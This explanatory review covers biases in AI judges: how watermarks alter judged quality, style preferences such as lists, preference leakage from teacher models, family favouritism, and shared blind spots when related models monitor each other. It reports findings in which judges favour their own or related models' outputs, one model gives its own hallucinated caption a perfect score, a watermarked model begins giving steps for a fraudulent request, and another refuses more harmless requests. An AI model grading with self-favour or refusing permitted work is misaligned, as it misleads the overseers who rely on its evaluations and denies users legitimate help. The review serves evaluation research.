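Familiar phrasing can accidentally reveal who produced a text. Developers also watermark text deliberately, so that anyone with a secret key can check whether their model produced it. Watermarks are useful for research on AI judges because an experimenter can switch them on or off while keeping the model and the prompt the same. Habits of style, such as writing in bulleted lists, are harder to isolate, but the evidence that they sway judges is stronger.

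### Green words, red words and a count

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) describes a common watermarking scheme that adds a step each time the model picks a token, which is roughly a word.

1. A function combines the secret key with the preceding words and uses the result to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words.
2. The model scores every possible next word as usual, and the watermark adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the scores of the green words.
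3. The model picks its next word using the adjusted scores, so green words come up more often than they otherwise would.
4. Later, a detector with the key rebuilds the split at each position and counts the green words.

The split depends on the preceding words, so a word can be green in one sentence and red in the next.

The scores are logarithmic, so a bonus of δ multiplies the odds of a green word against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. Suppose the model gives "big", which is green, and "large", which is red, a 50% chance each. The bonus raises the probability of "big" to 88%. If "big" had started at 1%, the bonus would have raised it only to 7%. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices between words that were about equally likely, though it sometimes leads the model to pick a word that would normally be unlikely.

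If G of the T words in a text are green, and the expected share without a watermark is γ, the detection score is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

If each word has a 50% chance of being green, an unmarked text of 200 words has an expected count of 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 × 200), or about 7.1. A text with 130 green words is 30 above expectation, so its z-score is about 4.2. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

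A watermark can also hide a message in the wording, such as a source label, that someone with the key can read. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) give the bonus to one half of the vocabulary to write a 0 and to the other half to write a 1. Their messages are 24 bits long, enough to distinguish almost 17 million sources, and they recovered more than 99% of them from 200-token texts by Llama 2 7B.

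An AI judge normally doesn't have the watermark key, so it can't tell which words were green or count them. It sees only slightly different wording.

### Why a watermark might change a grade

A judge might grade watermarked text differently for three reasons. The watermark may have damaged the text by forcing in a wrong or awkward word, in which case a lower grade is deserved. It may have made the text less familiar to the judge, since the bonus steers the generating model away from its most probable words. Or the judge may have recognised the pattern and changed the grade because of the source it infers, and only in this case would the watermark work like a source label.

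Some watermarks preserve the model's word probabilities, which makes them a useful control. A model's choice of words already involves chance: if it gives a word a probability of 80%, it picks that word about 80% of the time. The Gumbel watermark keeps these probabilities but replaces the random numbers with numbers calculated from the key and the preceding words. In the version that Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, set out, each candidate word v with probability p gets a number R between 0 and 1, and the model picks the word with the largest value of

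R^(1/p)

Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 0.8 and "large" 0.2, and the key produces 0.5 for "big" and 0.9 for "large". Raising each of the key's numbers to the power of one over the word's probability gives 0.5^1.25 ≈ 0.42 for "big" and 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59 for "large", so the model writes "large", which has the higher result. Across many keys, it would still write "big" 80% of the time. The detector recalculates the key's numbers and checks whether the chosen words tend to have high ones.

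Averaged over keys, this watermark does not make any word more likely, so it should not make the text worse or less familiar. The table shows the effect each explanation predicts on its own, averaged over many texts and keys.

| Comparison | Damage | Unfamiliarity | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text against green-and-red text | Marked text scores lower | Marked text scores lower | Score shifts if the judge knows the pattern |
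| The same, using only pairs with equal perplexity for the judge | Marked text scores lower | No difference | Score shifts if the judge knows the pattern |
| Unmarked text against text with a probability-preserving watermark | No difference | No difference | Score shifts if the judge knows the pattern |

To test recognition directly, researchers could train a judge on text marked with one key, then have it compare text marked with that key to text marked equally strongly with another. Both watermarks should lower the text's quality by about the same amount. The training would also make the first key's text more familiar, so the researchers would still need to match the pairs on perplexity. A second judge trained on the other key would show whether the preference follows the key.

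The control is limited because the guarantee covers only the average over keys, and an experiment with one key can still produce unusual text. With a single key, a model using the Gumbel watermark always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and a repeated phrase can make the model repeat the next word too. The marked and unmarked versions also need the same settings for how the model picks its words, or the comparison will measure the effect of those settings as well.

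### Early evidence from GPT-3.5

In an early experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 strongly preferred text without a watermark. In *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking*, Singh and Zou (2023) had Llama 2 7B continue the openings of 1,003 Wikipedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts, once with a green-and-red watermark and once without. GPT-3.5 compared the two continuations in random order. It preferred the unmarked text in 67.4% of cases and the marked text in 25.5%, and called the rest ties. On a subset of 200 news stories, GPT-4 preferred the unmarked text 75% of the time.

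The watermark was strong, multiplying the odds of a green word by about 55 (δ = 4). GPT-3.5 gave the marked text lower scores mainly for coherence, depth and use of examples, and rated accuracy as equal in more than half of the pairs. At δ = 2, a detector with the key could still find the watermark, but GPT-3.5's preference for the unmarked text was much weaker. This pattern is consistent with the watermark damaging the text, although a stronger watermark would also make the text less familiar to the judge.

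Singh and Zou treat the preference as evidence that the judge could distinguish marked from unmarked text, but a judge can prefer the better of two texts without noticing a watermark in either. They also trained a small neural network to label texts as marked or unmarked, and it was right 71% of the time without the key. This shows the watermark left traces in the wording, but the network had learned from labelled examples, which GPT-3.5 did not have.

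A second watermark, designed to preserve the word probabilities, produced almost the same result, with GPT-3.5 preferring unmarked text by 67.5% to 25.3%. This gap should not have appeared if the watermark had worked as designed and the texts had differed in no other way. One possible reason is that the experiment used a single key. The trained network also identified this watermark more than 80% of the time, so something about the key or the way the marked text was generated had changed the wording. The comparison therefore cannot serve as a control to show whether damage or unfamiliarity caused the preference.

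### Lower reward scores, and a way to raise them

Verma and colleagues tested seven models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, using a green-and-red watermark and a Gumbel watermark. GPT-4o-mini, given correct and incorrect reference answers, scored the models' TruthfulQA answers for truthfulness. Watermarked answers scored lower, especially those with the green-and-red watermark. In a separate test on 1,024 prompts, a reward model's scores also fell as the watermark became stronger.

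Much of this drop was probably deserved, because the watermarks changed the content of the models' answers. When asked how to get a credit card in a dog's name, an unmarked 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered that this was highly unlikely to be possible, while the watermarked version began listing the steps. Another small model, Phi-3-Mini, refused more harmless requests when watermarked.

Verma and colleagues report that the effects persist after controlling for perplexity, but their test is indirect. They generated several watermarked answers to each prompt and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. This did not raise reward scores with the green-and-red watermark and raised them only slightly with the Gumbel watermark. If unfamiliarity had caused the lower scores, choosing the most familiar answer should have helped more. But the researchers did not compare watermarked and unwatermarked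 answers with equal perplexity, and an answer that is familiar to one model may not be familiar to the reward model. The result makes unfamiliarity a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

Their remedy is to generate several marked answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the watermark lowers the average by ε, then

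average of the best of n marked answers ≥ unmarked average − ε + σ√(ln n / (π ln 2))

The last term is about 0.56σ for two answers, so a second attempt can make up for a loss of up to that size. For four answers, the term is at least 0.80σ. In the experiments, two to four attempts largely restored truthfulness and safety, and the detector missed watermarked texts about as often as before.

Resampling offsets the damage without removing its cause. The unmarked model had only one attempt, and it would also have improved with the best of four. To use resampled answers in a study of watermarks and judges, researchers would need to give both versions the same number of attempts. The Gumbel watermark also had to be changed to produce several different answers, and the changed version no longer preserves the word probabilities. In a choice between two words, for example, one with a probability of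 90% would come up only about 82% of the time.

### Errors that a doctor can confirm

The clearest evidence of damage comes from medicine. Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, tested five watermarks on 2,000 US medical licensing exam questions and on other questions that included medical images. They set each watermark just strong enough for a detector to catch 99% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. Gemini 3 Flash then checked the answers for specific errors, without being told which had a watermark.

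Watermarking often barely changed accuracy, but it made the reasoning worse. Under a version of Google's SynthID that does not preserve the word probabilities, Phi-4 14B's accuracy fell by 3.2 points from 81.4%, while the share of its responses that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Some watermarked answers contained invented drugs such as "Pentaprazole" (the real one is pantoprazole), and one mentioned "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels.

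A physician who did not know which texts were watermarked checked 650 of the judge's assessments. The two agreed substantially on the number of invented terms (Cohen's kappa 0.75) but less on real terms used wrongly (0.42), so at least some of the damage is real and not a matter of the judge's taste. Perplexity rose steadily with the strength of the watermark in every model, but it did not track the drops in accuracy or the flaws in reasoning. Researchers therefore need to measure perplexity and quality separately, because a text can become less familiar to a model without getting worse.

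Rieff and colleagues found that DipMark, which preserves word probabilities on average, did the least damage. Even with DipMark, Phi-4's rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose by a statistically significant 3.6 points. They attribute this to their use of a fixed key, which DipMark's guarantee does not cover.

These results also show that two answers with the same final choice can differ in quality. A study that matched marked and unmarked answers only on whether they were correct could mistake a judge's response to bad reasoning for a response to the watermark. Length can cause a similar problem. Four reasoning models produced 36% to 69% more text on average when both their private reasoning and their answers carried a strong green-and-red watermark. Part of the increase came from repeatedly rechecking facts they had already established. Marking only the final answer avoided both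 the extra length and the loss of quality.

### A slight edge for marked text

Watermarks do not always lower the grade. Janas and colleagues had Mistral 7B write product reviews and social media posts, then asked Gemma 4 31B which of two versions was more believable as a real person's writing. Gemma chose the watermarked version by 49.0% to 39.7% for texts of 127 tokens, and by 53.7% to 43.4% for texts of 200 tokens.

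The researchers suggest that the watermark made the wording more varied and so a little less typical of AI. In a separate set of texts by Llama 2 7B, the watermark roughly doubled the median perplexity as measured by Gemma 4 31B, from 4.22 to 9.58. If the watermarked Mistral texts were also less familiar to Gemma, it slightly preferred the less familiar version, the reverse of the usual familiarity effect. But Gemma was judging authenticity rather than quality, and a judge looking for signs of AI writing has good reason to rate predictable text lower.

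The two versions also differed in how Mistral chose words. It always took the highest-scoring word after the watermark's bonus for the marked text, but picked at random from the more probable words for the unmarked text. This alone could have changed the tone or variety of the wording. The samples were probably small, too. The researchers analysed the vocabulary of about 150 Mistral texts per version, and if the judge compared a similar number of pairs, leads of 9 and 10 points could easily be due to chance.

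### People see no difference in a better-controlled test

Sander and colleagues, at Meta, ran a cleaner comparison with human raters. Their TextSeal watermark builds on the Gumbel method but switches at random between two keys, so the same prompt can produce different answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 6,000 questions in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, with and without the watermark, keeping all other settings the same. Three people compared each pair of answers without knowing which was watermarked.

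The majority preferred the marked answer in 643 pairs and the unmarked one in 620, and the other 4,737 pairs were ties. The marked answers had a net lead of 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.4. This is good evidence that people saw no meaningful difference in quality on average. These texts are therefore suitable for testing AI judges, because neither damage nor unfamiliarity should produce a large preference.

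The study did not examine how AI judges respond to the watermark. These five studies measure quality or preference, and none tests whether a judge treats a watermark as a sign of who produced the text. A judge could in principle recognize a watermark, because Sander and colleagues found that a model trained on marked text picks up a detectable trace of it. A judge trained on a producer's marked text might therefore find that producer's pattern familiar, even without the key. For now, the best-supported reason for a judge to score watermarked text lower is that watermarking can damage the text.

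### Style can identify a producer without a key

Models' writing also has unplanned patterns, such as a typical length, frequent lists, a formal or friendly tone, and recurring phrases. Together, these can identify the model that wrote a text.

A classifier may detect signs of a text's producer that a judge cannot use, so its success does not show that the judge can identify the producer. Singh and Zou's network found traces of a watermark after training on labelled examples, and the classifier in the story experiment could identify the producer about half the time. But the language models that Bai and colleagues tested could not reliably name the producer of a text.

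A judge does not need to identify the producer for style to affect the verdict. It only needs to like the style.

### Lists, length and tone

Markdown is a simple way to add headings, bold type and bullet points to text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared how often people and five AI judges preferred an answer formatted with it. People chose the formatted version 57% of the time, but four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Some preference for formatting is reasonable, because it can make an answer easier to read. The bias is therefore the excess over the human rate, which was between 17 and 40 percentage points for those four judges.

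Other formatting tests ask judges about a quality that formatting cannot affect. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) showed judges the same correct answer with and without a bullet point in front, and asked which version was more faithful to the facts. Any consistent preference must therefore be a bias. But the order of the two versions was fixed, so position bias could affect the result. The effect also depended on the length of the text after the bullet point, so a judge's score on this test may not predict how it treats formatting in longer answers.

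EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University. To test the effect of style, the researchers rewrote existing answers, changing one feature of the presentation at a time, and recorded how often the judges reversed their choice.

| Change in presentation | Average share of verdicts reversed |
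|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

For GPT-4o, the list format reversed 39.4% of verdicts. In a separate test, changing the length of an answer reversed 36.6% of its verdicts.

These rates may be higher than in everyday use. The researchers drew on 1,830 cases in which human raters unanimously disagreed with a model's judgment, and judges may be unusually easy to sway in such cases. EconoTimes does not say whether the 39.4% is a share of those cases. Some reversals may also be justified, because a rewrite that makes an answer more comprehensive or practical can change its content as well as its appearance, and a longer answer may contain more useful information. The length effect would be easier to interpret if the rewrites added words but no new facts.

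The effect of a style also depends on what the judge is asked to assess. When Janas and colleagues asked Gemma which text seemed more human, it sometimes faulted the unmarked version for sounding formal or "corporate" and sometimes favoured the marked one for its conversational tone. If Gemma had been asked about quality instead, a professional tone might have helped the unmarked version.

### How a taste becomes an advantage

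A judge that likes lists will favour producers that write lists, even if it treats every producer the same. Suppose producer A uses lists in a share a of its answers, and producer B in a share b. Their answers are equally good, and the judge picks the one with a list with probability h when only one has a list. When both or neither have one, each wins half the time. Producer A's win rate is then

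a(1 − b)h + b(1 − a)(1 − h) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

which simplifies to

½ + (h − ½)(a − b)

The advantage depends on the strength of the judge's taste and on how much the two producers differ in their habits. If A uses lists in 70% of its answers and B in 20%, the preference rates from *Judging the Judges* would give these results:

| Evaluator | Picks the formatted answer | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
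| No preference | 50% | 50.0% |
| Human annotators | 57% | 53.5% |
| Lowest of the four judges | 73% | 61.5% |
| Highest of the four judges | 97% | 73.5% |

If producer A is also the judge, its preference for a style will look like self-preference. Measured against human verdicts, the judge would seem to favour itself by 8 to 20 points, which is similar to some of the biases that remained in the controlled studies of self-preference. Yet in this example the judge neither recognises its own text nor treats it differently from anyone else's. The usual explanation, familiarity, isn't needed either, because a judge could favour lists without lists being more predictable to it than plain paragraphs.

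Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model, but that would not remove this effect if the substitute used fewer lists. Rewriting both answers in the same style is a more direct check. When Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues did this, one Llama model's measured bias fell by more than half. But the rewriting could also have hidden some differences in quality, so researchers should have people check the rewritten versions or compare them with an answer key.

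The same preference can make a judge seem to undervalue its own work. If a judge writes in plain paragraphs but prefers lists, then a is smaller than b and the formula gives it a win rate below 50%. If the two producers' habits were reversed, the judge with the 73% preference would choose its own equally good answers only 38.5% of the time. Some of the negative biases that Yang and colleagues found, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, could have arisen this way. Researchers could check this by comparing how often each model uses a style with how strongly it favours that style in other models' answers.

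## Judges that share training with the model they grade

A judge that favors certain habits of style gives an advantage to outputs that share them, and a model can acquire those habits by training on the judge's text. Developers often train new models on text from stronger ones, which costs less than paying people to write examples. The new model, called the student, picks up tone and layout as well as knowledge from the stronger one, called the teacher. If the teacher later grades the student, the student may score better than an equally good model with a different teacher.

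Leaderboards commonly guard against self-preference by leaving the judge's answers out of the ranking. This doesn't address any bias toward models trained on the judge's outputs or other models from the same developer.

### From teacher to student

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines preference leakage as occurring when a judge related to the teacher model scores the student higher than an equally capable, unrelated judge would. The name comes from data leakage, in which test questions get into a model's training data. The paper distinguishes three ways the judge and the teacher can be related. They may be the same model. One may inherit from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs. Or they may belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do.

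The main experiment covers the first kind. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained separate copies of the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They avoided the chat versions, which might already have learned from other models' text. The trained models answered the 500 questions of Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0. The three original models then compared these answers in pairs.

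For two judges A and B, each with its own student, the leakage score is

score = ½ × [(own_A − avg_A) / avg_A + (own_B − avg_B) / avg_B]

Here own_A is the win rate that judge A gives its own student against B's student, and avg_A is the average win rate that the two judges give A's student. The terms for B work the same way.

On AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. When the students are well matched, the score roughly equals the gap between the judges in percentage points, which is 18.3 here.

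Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students cannot create the gap by itself. These are the scores averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Judges and teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

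Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini. The formula cannot show which judge in a pair is responsible, so Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favoured its students most, and Llama least, relative to the annotators' majority verdicts. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama do not prove that both are neutral, because two judges with the same tastes would agree about each other's students and score zero even if both marked down the students of every other teacher.

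### How far the favour travels

Li and colleagues varied the relationship between judge and teacher using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

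In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model trained on the judge's text wrote the training data for a second Mistral model. The second model was never trained directly on the judge's text, but it kept most of the advantage, even on new prompts. A developer could therefore train a model on data from an apparently unrelated model and still pass on the judge's habits.

For the family tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash remained the teachers, but other models from their families were the judges. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same series as the teachers, produced a modest score, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro produced a small one. The older judges' score may be lower because they are less closely related to the teachers, or because they are less consistent. A judge that picks at random gives every student 50%, so inconsistency pulls the score towards zero even if the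 judge is biased.

Leakage also depends on how the student learns from the teacher. Training on the teacher's full answers gave the 23.6% score. The score was 5.2% when the teacher only chose between two existing answers and the student learned from those choices, and −2.7% when the student only saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt. When the teacher's answers were mixed with text by people or other models, leakage fell in proportion to the teacher's share of the training data, with no threshold below which it disappeared. The smallest students showed the most leakage. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly learn features that recur in every answer, such as format.

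### Why leakage is hard to spot

Anyone can see whether a judge appears in its own ranking, but developers seldom disclose which models' text they trained on. Judges also seem unable to recognize their "students", the models trained on their output. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their own students' answers, accuracy ranged from 41% to 53% for single answers and from 30% to 52% for pairs, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained for this task, correctly identified which of three students had produced an answer 82% of the time. The students' answers therefore do carry traces of their teachers, even if the judges cannot detect them.

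Rewriting the answers showed that style explains part of the leakage. Another model, Qwen3-8B, removed either the style or the format of the answers while trying to keep their meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style and to 9.8% without the original format. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered it only from 18.8% to between 14% and 15%, so most of that pair's leakage came from something else or survived the rewriting. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

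Evidence from real leaderboards is more limited. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge, and its ranking includes three Vicuna models, which were trained on text from GPT models. Compared with LMArena, where people vote, AlpacaEval ranked the Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher and the judge one place higher. The three Vicuna models' combined gain of only four places could have many causes.

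### Favour between siblings

A judge can show family bias toward a model that shares its origin, even if neither model was trained on the other's outputs. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found this bias in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by comparing the two models' scores with human ratings. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured it without human ratings in four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, and no judge graded its own text.

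The obvious calculation is whether a Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than it supports other families' answers. By this measure Qwen looks heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi looks neutral. But Qwen's answers won the most comparisons overall and Yi's the fewest, so the measure mostly tracks quality. Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge:

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three | Difference in points |
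|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 |

The Llama difference reflects rounding. All four differences are statistically significant, and they average 6.7 points. Adjusting for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons did not shrink the effect, although the two annotators agreed only moderately. The average may understate how much these judges favour related models when they judge by content rather than position, because more than half of the verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places, and each reversal counted as a tie. The difference was 21 points among pairs with consistent verdicts, but those pairs are a selected group in which some judges appear much more often than others.

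The family effect is closely tied to familiarity. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family as to text from other families (a perplexity of about 2 versus 4). Adding this difference to the regression cut the family effect by 61%, but the remaining effect was still significant. Awuni and colleagues point out that the 61% does not estimate how much of the effect familiarity causes, because something else could make the text both more predictable and more appealing.

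### Judges that read images

Developers of models that take both images and text often reuse one another's components, so studying these models can show which part of a common origin matters. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 such models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, producing about 1.3 million scores.

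To separate favour from quality, the researchers arranged the average scores in a grid, with a row for each producer and a column for each judge. They rescaled each column to the same mean and spread to remove differences in severity between judges, then did the same to each row to remove differences in quality between producers. A positive entry means a judge, relative to its own usual scores, rates a producer higher than the other judges do.

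All 12 models had positive entries for their own captions, both with and without the human captions. Favour also extended to related models. Four of the models, including Molmo, which comes from a different developer, use a version of Alibaba's Qwen as their language component. Nine of the 12 entries in which one of these four judged another were positive. Only one other group of four models, or a few tied groups, had more. Each row averages zero and the model's own entry is positive, so the remaining entries must average slightly below zero. Nine positive entries out of 12 is therefore stronger evidence of favour than it would be if the remaining entries averaged zero.

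LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, favoured two later LLaVA models, with entries of 1.40 and 1.30. One reuses the component that connects LLaVA-1.5's image and language parts, along with some of LLaVA-1.5's training data. The other learned partly from image descriptions written by a LLaVA model.

These entries are in standard deviations, so they show direction better than size. One extreme score can also distort a whole row. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL so low that Qwen2.5-VL's self-preference score was 0.49, but it rose to 0.93 when the researchers excluded LLaVA-1.5. The study covers only captions. It found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favour each other, though they have no publicly known connection. Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared training data or similar training standards could explain this, but they cannot check either because developers of closed models do not publish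 the details.

### Cases with little or no family favour

Newer models do not always favour others from their own family. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations of how parts of a neural network work, written by agents running on four different models. On task accuracy, each judge scored its own family's agent slightly higher than the other judge did (0.73 against 0.67 for the GPT agent, and 0.90 against 0.85 for the Gemini agent). On description quality, however, GPT-5.4 scored the GPT agent lower than Gemini did (0.48 against 0.58). This is a limited check because it used only two judges, but it found no consistent preference for a judge's own family.

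Judges can even penalize models that resemble them. The six judges in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) include models that refine many words of a text at once and ordinary models that write one token at a time. Two of the six marked down answers from models that generate text the same way they do.

An experiment on character, the set of dispositions and values that developers train into a model, also found only a weak effect. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or family only slightly. Judges were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author belonged to their own family. This was one person's experiment on a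 single kind of writing, so it cannot rule out stronger favouritism elsewhere. It suggests that judges with different characters can score differently without strongly favouring models like themselves.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two related models may also believe the same false things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with multiple-choice questions. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so their measure, called CAPA, corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does:

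similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each chooses according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. It therefore counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which some earlier measures did not. If the models give the right option average probabilities of p and q, and every question has n options, then

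expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / (n − 1)

Two unrelated models that each average 60% accuracy on questions with four options would be expected to agree about 41% of the time (0.36 + 0.16/3). If two models with that accuracy actually agree 60% of the time, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.32. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more often than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

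Nine judges graded 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models answered in their own words, and the judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

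Part of the correlation arises because capable judges resemble capable models, which deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained significant for all nine judges. It was generally weaker for the largest judges, at 0.35 to 0.45 for the four Qwen and Llama models with 32 billion parameters or more.

### Favouritism or a shared blind spot?

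A judge with no preference for models like itself could still produce the result that Goel and colleagues compare to affinity bias, the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. Suppose a judge and two producers each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge accepts any answer that matches its own. Producer A makes the same mistake as the judge on 200 questions and misses 100 others that the judge gets right. The judge accepts the 200 shared mistakes and the 600 answers that both got right, so A scores 80%. Producer B is just as accurate, but it repeats only 50 of the judge's mistakes and misses 250 questions that the judge gets right, so it scores 50% under the same rule.

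In the study by Koyama and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an image caption that described pieces of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not in the picture, then gave its caption a perfect score. Most other judges scored the caption below their usual average. It is hard to tell from a single case whether Gemini favoured its own wording or mistook the wood for beehives again when grading.

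A direct test would show a judge the same wrong answer from a related model and from an unrelated one. A judge that accepts both equally often is failing to recognise the mistake, but one that accepts the related model's answer more often is favouring that model. Roytburg and colleagues ran a version of this test for self-preference, replacing the judge's wrong answers with the same wrong answers from other models. Most of the apparent favouritism disappeared, though not for every judge. None of these studies ran the test for model families. The available evidence suggests that both mechanisms operate, but on different tasks. Shared mistakes are the simpler explanation for factual questions, where Goel and colleagues found their effect. They explain less of preference leakage, which is weakest in mathematics and shrinks when the style changes, and where the judge seems to reward habits that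 the student model learned from its teacher.

For someone choosing a grader, favour mainly distorts rankings by placing models related to the judge above equally good rivals. The effect can be larger than the differences a ranking is meant to detect. Awuni and colleagues found that favour averaged 6.7 points, which is more than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten, although a gap between win rates is not quite the same quantity. When every candidate comes from the judge's own family, much of this favour cancels out, but some may remain because one candidate may have learned more from the judge than another.

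A shared blind spot is worse when the grader's job is to catch errors. If the producer and the grader both miss a security flaw, hiding the producer's name or rewriting the code in another style will not help the grader find it. A second grader from the same family may add little. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B answered factual questions with prompts that cited a false authority. A second check within the Qwen family raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o did better as the checker on three of the four kinds of misleading prompt, though that may be because it is a stronger model.

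Garg cites evidence that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, which might make a closely related model the best monitor. His own results give that idea little support, since family membership did not help judges recognise character. However, using a grader from another developer does not guarantee independence. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models become more alike as the models become more capable, even across developers.

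## Tests written and graded by models

A model can gain an advantage before anyone grades its answers, because models now write many of the questions, answer keys and rubrics in the tests that other models take. The method goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write questions that test for behaviours such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. One model can now carry out every step of a test, and it or its relatives can gain at each step:

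| Step | Possible advantage |
|---|---|
| Writing the questions | The questions cover topics the writer knows well, in wording it understands easily |
| Writing the answer key or rubric | The key repeats the writer's mistakes, or the rubric rewards features its own answers usually have |
| Grading the responses | The judge misses errors it would make itself, or favours a familiar style |

### Mistakes in the answer key

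Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four other models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then take one another's tests and their own. The tests differed in difficulty, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy, A, by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, R. They then compared the result with the same ratio on a human-written test:

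self-bias = A(own test) / R(own test) − A(human test) / R(human test)

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. For example, the reference models might average 60% on both a human-written test and a test written by the model being evaluated. If that model also scored 60% on the human-written test, a self-bias of 0.103 would mean it scored about 66% on the test it wrote.

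To find the cause, the researchers measured the bias again, this time with the model supplying only one part of the test. When the model supplied the questions, OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators, rewording the questions and writing the answer key.

| What the model supplied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language |
|---|---|---|
| New wording for human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
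| The questions, but not their wording or the key | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The answer key for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

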